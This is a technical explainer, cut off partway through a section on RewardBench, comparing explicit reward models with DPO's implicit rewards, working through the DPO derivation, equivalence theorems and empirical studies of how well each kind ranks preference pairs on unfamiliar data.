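# Explicit reward models, DPO's implicit rewards and the generation-verification gap

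## Explicit reward models, DPO and the claim in dispute

Preference tuning is a late stage of training a language model. Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference tuning, they adjust it further using comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use comparisons in large part because they are often easier to collect than expert answers written from scratch.

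Developers can tune a language model on the comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which fits the language model to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The tuned model's probabilities then provide a score for any response, so DPO yields a reward model as a by-product. Researchers call the separately trained reward model explicit and DPO's by-product implicit.

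RLHF has to keep four models in memory at once and DPO only two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). But RLHF often gives better results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training on fresh samples beats direct fitting to a fixed dataset. A popular explanation is that judging a response is easier than producing one, so a model that only has to judge learns more from the same comparisons. This explanation combines several claims that need different evidence.

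### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual assumption is that some hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ lies behind the choices, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have hidden rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a rater prefers the first with probability

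$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a reward lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change these probabilities, a fact DPO depends on. The model is a simplification. Swamy and colleagues use it for most of their analysis but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled across raters, which is what large datasets contain.

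An explicit reward model starts life as a language model, often the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. A language model turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a vector, its hidden representation, and then turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the last step with a linear layer that outputs one number, the scalar head. If $h_{x,y}$ is the vector for the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ the weights of the head, the reward is the inner product $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. Training adjusts both the head and the network beneath it to minimise the average logistic loss over the preference pairs:

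$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is ordinary binary classification. The loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the two responses have equal scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. If the preferred response scores 3 points lower, the loss is about 3.05.

To test the result, researchers hold back some pairs and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this ranking accuracy and count a tie as half a success. The measure ignores how far apart the two scores are.

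### From a reward model to a policy

In the second stage of RLHF the language model takes the role of a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces, so it grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained to maximize the score without a penalty can collapse onto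 a few high-scoring answers.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients of this objective cannot pass directly through the sampling step. Practitioners have therefore used reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### How DPO does without the separate reward model

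The derivation begins with the same objective. Fix a prompt, divide the objective by $-\beta$ and turn the maximisation into a minimisation. The policy must now minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big]$$

Next, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy according to the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

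The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Because the penalty keeps it spread over many responses, researchers often call such a policy soft-optimal.

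The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model looks only at differences, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a preference through two policies and nothing else. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and the loss of the explicit reward model turns into the DPO loss:

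$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred response, and $\Delta_l$ is the same log-ratio for the rejected one. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio of a response is its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

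The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the largest weights.

In theory, the implicit form has no disadvantage. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, a log-ratio of this form can represent any reward function up to a prompt-dependent constant, which preferences cannot reveal. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The two kinds of reward model are also very similar in practice. Razin and colleagues stress that developers can train both from the same language model,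 on the same data, with the same loss. They differ in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies its head to one vector that represents the whole response, while an implicit reward model adds up a log-ratio for each token. The implicit model's underlying policy can also generate responses, so raising the reward of a response makes the policy more likely to write it.

Swamy and colleagues drop the reference policy from the implicit reward and score a response by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. They call this a local reward model, in contrast to the explicit or "global" kind. Dropping the reference lets them separate the effect of adding up tokens from the effect of measuring against a reference.

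### Offline training, online training and best-of-N

Standard DPO learns offline from a fixed set of preference pairs, whose responses may come from another model. RLHF with PPO is online because the policy keeps generating new responses during training, and the reward model scores them.

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of data, though, so DPO can also be run online. Swamy and colleagues sample 25 responses to each prompt from the policy, rank them with an explicit reward model, and use the top and bottom responses as a new preference pair for the ordinary DPO loss. This adds no new human judgement, because the reward model was trained on the original pairs. A simple comparison of "RLHF" with "DPO" may change the reward model, the source of the responses and the optimisation algorithm all at once, and any of these could explain a difference in the outcome. Swamy and colleagues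 use the same loss throughout, which rules out the algorithm as the explanation.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without further training the policy. The policy generates $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the difficulties of PPO. It takes a lot of compute because every query requires $N$ responses. In their dialogue experiment, the gains levelled off at about $N = 128$.

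### One pair, worked through

An implicit reward model can rank two responses correctly even when its own policy gives the worse one a higher probability. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and the two responses have the following natural-log probabilities.

| | Under the policy | Under the reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −42 | −45 | +3 | +0.3 |
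| Rejected response | −41 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The preferred response has the higher implicit reward, by 0.6, so the pair counts as a success in ranking accuracy. The Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers it is $\sigma(0.6)$, about 0.65. But the policy is still about 2.7 times likelier to write the rejected response, which has a log-probability of −41 against −42 for the preferred one. Training has greatly reduced that ratio, which was about 1,100 under the reference. The implicit reward depends on how much training changed each response's probability, so it can be higher for a response the policy is less likely to write.

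The objective can produce this result even when training is complete. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under a perfectly trained policy. It equals the ratio under the reference policy multiplied by $o^{1/\beta}$, where $o$ is the odds that raters prefer $y_w$. If about 65% of raters prefer $y_w$, the log-odds are 0.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratio is $-7 + 6 = -1$, the value in the table. The ideal policy favours $y_w$ here only if more than about 67% of raters prefer it. The same formula applies to RLHF, so an explicit reward model that scored $y_w$ 0.6 higher than the other response would lead to the same log-ratio.

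Chen and colleagues also calculate how low the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the loss must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked pair, $c$ is 7, so the threshold is 0.40, and the current loss is 0.44. If $c$ were 50, which is quite possible for long texts, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

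In practice the order seldom changes. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of dialogue preferences, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. They also tested finished models on another preference dataset. Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one in 42% of pairs, and Llama 2 7B Chat, a product of RLHF, in 40%. (They call this share "ranking accuracy" as well, but it compares the policy's likelihoods and not reward scores.)

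Length partly explains these low figures. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability of a response, and preferred responses tend to be longer. If the preferred response in the table had 30 tokens and the rejected one 20, the averages per token would be −1.4 and −2.05, and the order would reverse. But averaging raises the two models' shares only to 54% and 53%. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, likewise found that after DPO, average log-probability ranked only about half of the training pairs correctly. Because of this mismatch, they built a training method whose reward is that average.

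The example shows only that how well a model ranks responses and what it tends to write are different things, so evidence about one is not enough to establish the other. It does not show that a DPO policy writes bad responses. A log-probability of −41 is roughly one chance in a billion billion, so the policy will almost never produce either text in the table, and Chen and colleagues expressly decline to treat likelihood order as a measure of quality.

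### The open question and the three claims

The DPO paper left open how a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs, compared with one learned from an explicit reward function. In an early test, Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and ran them on news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. At sampling temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's beat them 26% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. These results favour DPO, but they cover only one shift in the data, and they compare the trained policies rather than PPO's explicit reward and DPO's implicit one. The paper called for a more comprehensive study.

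Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested the reward models directly and found that explicit ones rank responses better when the test data differ from the training data. They also repeated a conjecture from Dong and colleagues (2024) that generating preferred responses, as DPO's objective requires, is harder than learning to tell responses apart. The conjecture was used to explain the ranking result, and the explanation was soon extended to the quality of trained policies. This explanation contains three claims.

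**The ranking claim** is that explicit reward models rank new responses more accurately than implicit reward models built from the same language model and data. Held-out preference pairs can test this directly if the test specifies what "new" means. It could mean fresh pairs from the same source, paraphrases of familiar responses, or responses to a different kind of task, and each of these is a different challenge.

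**The verification claim** is that explicit reward models rank better than implicit ones because verification is easier than generation. On this view, an implicit reward model has to learn the harder skill to acquire the easier one, which makes it less accurate. This claim is about the cause, so it can be false even if every measurement behind the ranking claim is correct. Razin and colleagues accept that implicit reward models often rank worse, but argue that the verification claim is false. They prove that an implicit reward model can learn to verify without learning to generate, and they attribute its weakness to its sensitivity to particular tokens.

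**The policy claim** is that two-stage training produces better policies because of the gap between generation and verification. Swamy and colleagues defend a version of this claim for tasks in which the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. They propose that training a reward model first finds a simple reward, so the second stage has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Because this argument is about the search for a policy, refuting the verification claim would not by itself refute it. But Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why explicit reward models do better on held-out preference pairs, which Razin and colleagues explain differently.

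## Why the two methods should give the same policy in theory

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, whereas all three claims assume that they produce different ones. Two-stage training often does better in practice, so at least one of the idealised conditions must fail in a way that affects the result.

### Three responses, two routes

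Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters preferred A to B in three of four comparisons and B to C in three of four, and nobody compared A with C. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, and $\beta = 1$.

In two-stage training, the developer fits the rewards first. The Bradley-Terry model matches A's win rate of 3/4 over B when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 3/4$, which gives $r_A - r_B = \ln 3$, about 1.10. The difference between B and C is also $\ln 3$. Only differences matter, so we can set $r_C = 0$, which gives rewards of $2\ln 3$, $\ln 3$ and 0. The soft-optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^r$, so the probabilities are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, which makes them 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

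DPO reaches the same policy without first fitting a reward model. Its loss is lowest when the log-ratio of A exceeds that of B by $\ln 3$, and the log-ratio of B exceeds that of C by the same amount. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so A must be three times as probable as B, and B three times as probable as C. Since the probabilities sum to one, they are again 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

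| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Probability under either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.73 | 9/13 |
| B | 1.10 | −0.37 | 3/13 |
| C | 0 | −1.47 | 1/13 |

The explicit reward is 1.47 higher in every row. This offset is the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation, here $\ln(13/3)$. It doesn't change the optimal policy in the second stage either, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by a prompt-dependent constant have the same optimal policy. Both reward models also predict that A would beat C nine times in ten, although nobody compared that pair.

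### The general result

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a language model can represent as its weights vary, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. Every policy also defines a reward function, the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to a response's tokens (the "local" reward model of the previous section). Call the set of these functions $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$.

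According to Theorem 2.2 of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, direct fitting and two-stage training have the same optimum if $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ and both methods optimise exactly. The theorem covers the case without a reference policy, where the second stage maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

The proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood does not depend on parameterisation. If a coin lands heads in three of four tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.75 and the best estimate of the log-odds is $\ln 3$, which is the same estimate in another form. Both training methods maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function. One method stores it as a scalar reward $\hat r$ and the other as a policy $\hat\pi$, so $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.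 Reinforcement learning, the second stage of the explicit method, then finds the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$ and the language model can already represent $\hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns it unchanged.

Taken literally, the condition $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ is too strict for a real reward model, because a scalar head can output any number while a log-probability is never positive. The two sets only need to match up to a constant for each prompt.

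Swamy and colleagues also describe the two methods geometrically, as projections. Projecting onto a set means finding its nearest member, with distance measured here by KL divergence. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two kinds of projection. A forward projection averages over the data, while a reverse projection averages over the model's own outputs. Maximising likelihood is a forward projection, because it finds the model whose predicted preferences are closest to those in the dataset. DPO projects the dataset onto the policies in one step. RLHF first makes a forward projection from the dataset onto the reward functions, then a reverse projection from the chosen reward function onto the policies. The reverse projection requires sampling because it averages over responses that the policy generates. If the two sets match, the reward function chosen in the first step already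 corresponds to a policy, and the reverse projection returns that policy with zero KL divergence.

### What changes with a reference policy

Theorem 2.3 extends the result to DPO with a reference policy, but it needs an extra condition called realisability. Among all possible policies, the one that minimises the DPO loss and the one that maximises the likelihood without a reference must both lie in $\Pi$, the set of policies the model can represent.

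The condition is necessary because DPO's rewards have the form $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Subtracting $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from every function in $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ generally produces a different set, so the two methods no longer search among the same functions.

Suppose, for example, that there are two responses, A and B, and the model can represent only two policies, one that splits its probability 50:50 and one that favours A by 80:20. The 80:20 policy is the reference. Raters prefer A only one time in five, so the correct reward difference is $-\ln 4$. An explicit reward model restricted to $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ can represent only differences of 0 and $\ln 4$. The best fit is 0, which rewards both responses equally, so the second stage leaves the policy at 80:20. DPO can represent differences of $-\ln 4$ and 0, so it fits the data perfectly with $-\ln 4$ and moves the policy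 to 50:50. The resulting policies differ even though both methods optimised exactly and started from matching classes. Realisability fails because the policy that fits the preferences without a reference is 20:80, which this model cannot represent.

DPO does better in this case, but other mismatches favour RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses these cases in detail.

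Neither theorem requires the Bradley-Terry model to describe the raters accurately. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same equivalence for raters whose preferences differ. Both methods fit the same loss, so a wrong model of the raters causes the same error in both. The equivalence does require both methods to use the same $\beta$. If the developer in the three-response example ran the second stage of RLHF with a penalty weight of 2, the probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, while DPO with $\beta = 1$ would still give 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. An experimenter who tunes $\beta$ separately for each method is therefore comparing methods with different targets.

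### A disputed condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the response it was preferred to. This condition fails if the reference policy favours the less preferred response too strongly. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C had been in the ratio 1 : 9 : 81. Multiplying by 9 : 3 : 1 gives 1 : 3 : 9, so the optimal policy would favour C, the response that raters liked least. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases RLHF balances reward against closeness to the reference, whereas DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference, and that the two objectives are fundamentally different.

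This conclusion does not follow, because DPO also arrives at 1 : 3 : 9 here. Its loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by $\ln 3$, whichever response the reference favours. Yang and colleagues' own formula for the RLHF optimum matches the one that Chen and colleagues derived for a perfectly trained DPO policy. They also concede that RLHF produces a policy with the wrong order in these cases, so the property of the objective they have found, though real and perhaps unwelcome, is common to both methods.

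Their point about gradients is better. The weight of a pair in DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference, and they argue that training can stall before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. How serious this is depends on the size of the initial error. In the worked pair of the previous section, the reference favoured the rejected response by 7 in log-probability, with $\beta = 0.1$. Leaving out the constant factor $\beta$, the weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.33 when the two responses become equally likely, which is too small a drop to stall training. With an initial gap of 50, it falls to 0.007, which would slow training badly. But slow training is a failure of optimisation, and the theorems assume that optimisation succeeds. An explicit reward model is trained with the same logistic loss, so its gradients also shrink as its score differences grow.

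### Why sampling adds no information

Swamy and colleagues have a second reason to expect no advantage from two-stage training, and this one does not depend on matching classes. It is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $H$ stand for human preferences, $D$ for the dataset of comparisons and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The reward model learns about $H$ only through $D$, so

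$$I(H; \hat r) \le I(H; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the data can lose information about the raters but cannot create any. The reward model also inherits whatever its base model learned in earlier training, but DPO starts from that same base model.

When the policy generates new responses and the reward model labels them, the labels add no information about human preferences, because each one is calculated from $\hat r$. In the three-response example, a developer could draw a million pairs of A and C, have the reward model label them, and get back the 90% win rate it already predicted. A few human judgements of A against C would be more informative, because they could show that the 90% was wrong. Swamy and colleagues add that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy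 without drawing any samples, by working backwards through the tree of possible texts.

The argument applies only when the labels come from a reward model trained on the same data and from the same base model as DPO. The labels can add new information if people judge the fresh responses, if a program checks them (for example, by running code against tests), or if the reward model had extra data or a more capable base model.

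Even where it applies, the inequality limits only what a learner could extract from the data, and one learner may use the same information better than another. The product of two large primes fully determines its factors, but finding them can still be infeasible. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku, whose opening clues determine the solution, though a few more filled cells make it easier to find. Redundant samples might save computation in the same way. Losing information can even help, because four comparisons are a noisy sample of what raters think, and a reward model that smooths over the noise may come closer to their real preferences than one that reproduces it.

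### Where an explanation has to enter

If two-stage training does better under the conditions of the data-processing argument, some assumption must fail. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise concludes that how the two methods compare depends on the expressiveness of the models, the available data and misspecification.

The reward model and the policy may not cover the same class of functions. Shi and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Swamy and colleagues keep the two classes close in their experiments by starting both models from the same checkpoint. But even classes that contain the same functions can differ in how easily training finds them, so a simple reward might still narrow the search for a policy.

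Realisability is also doubtful. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that the derivation of DPO assumes a "tabular" policy class, one that contains every possible distribution over responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Swamy and colleagues' main summarisation experiments. Their largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, far too few to represent every distribution over those responses. Theorem 2.3 requires much less, only that the policy class contain certain optimal policies, but nobody can check this for a real language model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that when the policy class cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the nearest reward function that it can express, where "nearest" gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons.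 The policy then depends on which pairs the developer collected, and it can rank responses wrongly even with unlimited clean data.

In practice, optimisation is not exact, and Swamy and colleagues train most of their models for only one pass over the preference data. Parameterisation does not change the optimum of a likelihood, but it does change the path gradient descent takes towards it. If the estimate in the coin example starts at 0.5, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the probability moves it to 0.6, while a step of the same size on the log-odds moves it only to 0.506. Stopping early therefore gives different estimates under the two parameterisations. If A had won all four comparisons with B, a larger reward difference would always fit better, so there would be no optimum to reach and the policy would depend on when training stopped. Real datasets often have just one label per pair, and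 Yang and colleagues cite a result of Fisch and colleagues (2024) that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size.

Finally, the data are limited. The theorems hold for any number of comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues clarify in the later version of their paper, submitted to ICLR, that they apply to whole sets of optima. These sets are large when there are few comparisons. If we add a fourth response, D, to the example, with the same reference probability as the others, and no rater ever saw it, then any reward for D fits the data equally well. With a reward of 0 the policy would write D about 7% of the time, and with a reward of $3\ln 3$ about 68% of the time. All of these solutions are available to both methods and have the same likelihood. The architecture and the training procedure determine which solution each method finds, and therefore how it scores a response unlike any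 in its data.

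## How well the two kinds of reward model rank new responses

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. If the ranking claim is right, an explicit reward model tends to learn a better one than DPO does. To test this, researchers train both kinds of reward model from the same language model on the same pairs, then compare how accurately they rank the responses in new pairs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

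Lin and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They started with three open instruction-following language models, Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and trained each on one of three preference datasets. UltraFeedback has 340,000 pairs in which GPT-4 picked the better response. People chose the better response in the other two datasets. HH-RLHF has 115,000 pairs of replies from a chat assistant, and Arena has 22,000 pairs from a public website where visitors compare two chatbots.

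Every reward model was tested on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets: the two training datasets it had not seen, Nectar (more chat, again judged by GPT-4), WebGPT (long answers to questions from a web forum) and a set of summaries. Each run was repeated with three random seeds.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, about what a coin would give. On the other datasets it won over 90%. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, including two controlled ones, the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. The main results, in per cent, are averages over seeds:

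| Base model | Training data | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
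| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On the other datasets, the explicit model leads in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average. On the same dataset, the average gap is close to zero, but individual gaps range from 2.7 points in the explicit model's favour to 3.6 points against it.

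Switching to a different dataset lowers the accuracy of both kinds of model by far more than the gap between them. With Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF, for example, the explicit model's accuracy drops by 6.7 points and the implicit model's by 11.1. Some scores on the new dataset are barely better than guessing. The two Gemma-2B models trained on Arena rank 54% and 52% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly.

In Lin and colleagues' breakdown of the Gemma-2B results by test set, the explicit model leads in 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. The implicit model is about a point better when trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, all of which contain chat. It falls furthest behind, by 5 points, when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap grows with the size of the shift between training and test data. Some of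 the figures fit that explanation, but the implicit model is also 1.3 points ahead when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on summaries, which is not a small shift.

Switching datasets changes the prompts, responses and judges together, so they also ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of raters. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit model did better in both tests. Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO's policy did better than PPO's on the same shift from Reddit to news, so better ranking does not necessarily mean a better trained policy.

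None of these datasets covers mathematics or programming. Razin and colleagues later found that implicit reward models can do better than explicit ones when the task changes to one of these subjects.

### Different training for the two kinds

Lin and colleagues trained the two kinds of model with different settings. The explicit models had one pass over the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and the DPO models had two passes at $1\times10^{-6}$, with $\beta = 0.03$. They searched for settings separately for each kind, kept those with the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and used them for every other dataset.

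A separate search is reasonable, because the best learning rate for one loss may be a poor one for another. But it leaves open whether the schedule or the type of reward model caused the difference in accuracy. Their search results for Gemma-7B help, because they include settings that both kinds shared:

| Passes | Learning rate | Explicit | Implicit, β = 0.03 | Implicit, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
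| 1 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 81.1 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| 1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 81.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 81.2 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 80.9 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

The explicit model leads by 0.7 to 3 points under every shared schedule, so its advantage on UltraFeedback does not come from the schedule. However, these figures are for familiar data, while the 90% win rate is for unfamiliar data. A second pass might have fitted the implicit models more closely to their own dataset but made them less accurate on other data, and the search did not measure that.

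### Separating the token sum from the reference policy

Comparing only an explicit reward model with a DPO model does not show whether the token sum or the reference policy causes a difference in accuracy. Swamy and colleagues therefore also included their local reward model, a version of DPO's implicit reward model without the reference policy.

All three kinds of model started from the same Pythia checkpoint, which had already learned to summarise Reddit posts, and trained for one pass on the same 92,900 pairs of summaries. On held-out pairs, the explicit model performed best, followed by the reference-free model and then DPO. This order held across three random seeds, even though Lin and colleagues had found no consistent difference on data similar to the training data. The validation set has 83,800 pairs, so the sampling error in each accuracy would be only about 0.2 points.

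Swamy and colleagues call their measure both validation likelihood and validation accuracy, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while likelihood also depends on the margin. In the first section's worked example, the implicit rewards differed by 0.6, for a loss of 0.44. If training had moved the policy only a tenth as far, the difference would be 0.06 and the loss 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally, yet the ranking would still be correct. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still do poorly on likelihood because its score differences are too small.

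Their next test, best-of-N, avoids this problem because picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the scores. They sampled summaries at low temperature from the fine-tuned starting model and from an offline DPO policy, used each reward model to pick one, and asked GPT-4o to judge the picks. The reward models must tie at N = 1, where there is only one summary to pick. As N grew, the models separated into the same order as on the validation pairs, with the explicit model first, the reference-free one second and DPO third.

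Swamy and colleagues describe this as a perfect correlation between validation performance and best-of-N performance. Three kinds of reward model can be ordered in only six ways, so one match could easily be luck, but the result is more convincing because the order held for samples from both policies. Swamy and colleagues count best-of-N as a test on unfamiliar data because the summaries came from new policies. The prompts were still Reddit posts, so it corresponds to the test in which Lin and colleagues changed only the responses. The two groups agree that the explicit model does better there.

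The win rate also rose when a DPO model used its implicit reward to pick one of several summaries it had written, though an explicit reward model picking from the same summaries raised it significantly more. A DPO policy is already the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and picking the sample with the highest $\hat r$ gives the reward still more weight, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. The gain shows that the implicit reward contains useful information that ordinary sampling from the policy does not fully use.

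### What RewardBench found

Public leaderboards cover many more models than either experiment. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used one, measures ranking accuracy on 2,985 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code. It also includes test sets from four older preference datasets, which together count for half as much as each of the other categories. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues evaluated over 80 models, including explicit reward models, which they call classifiers, and chat models trained with DPO, which they scored by their implicit reward.

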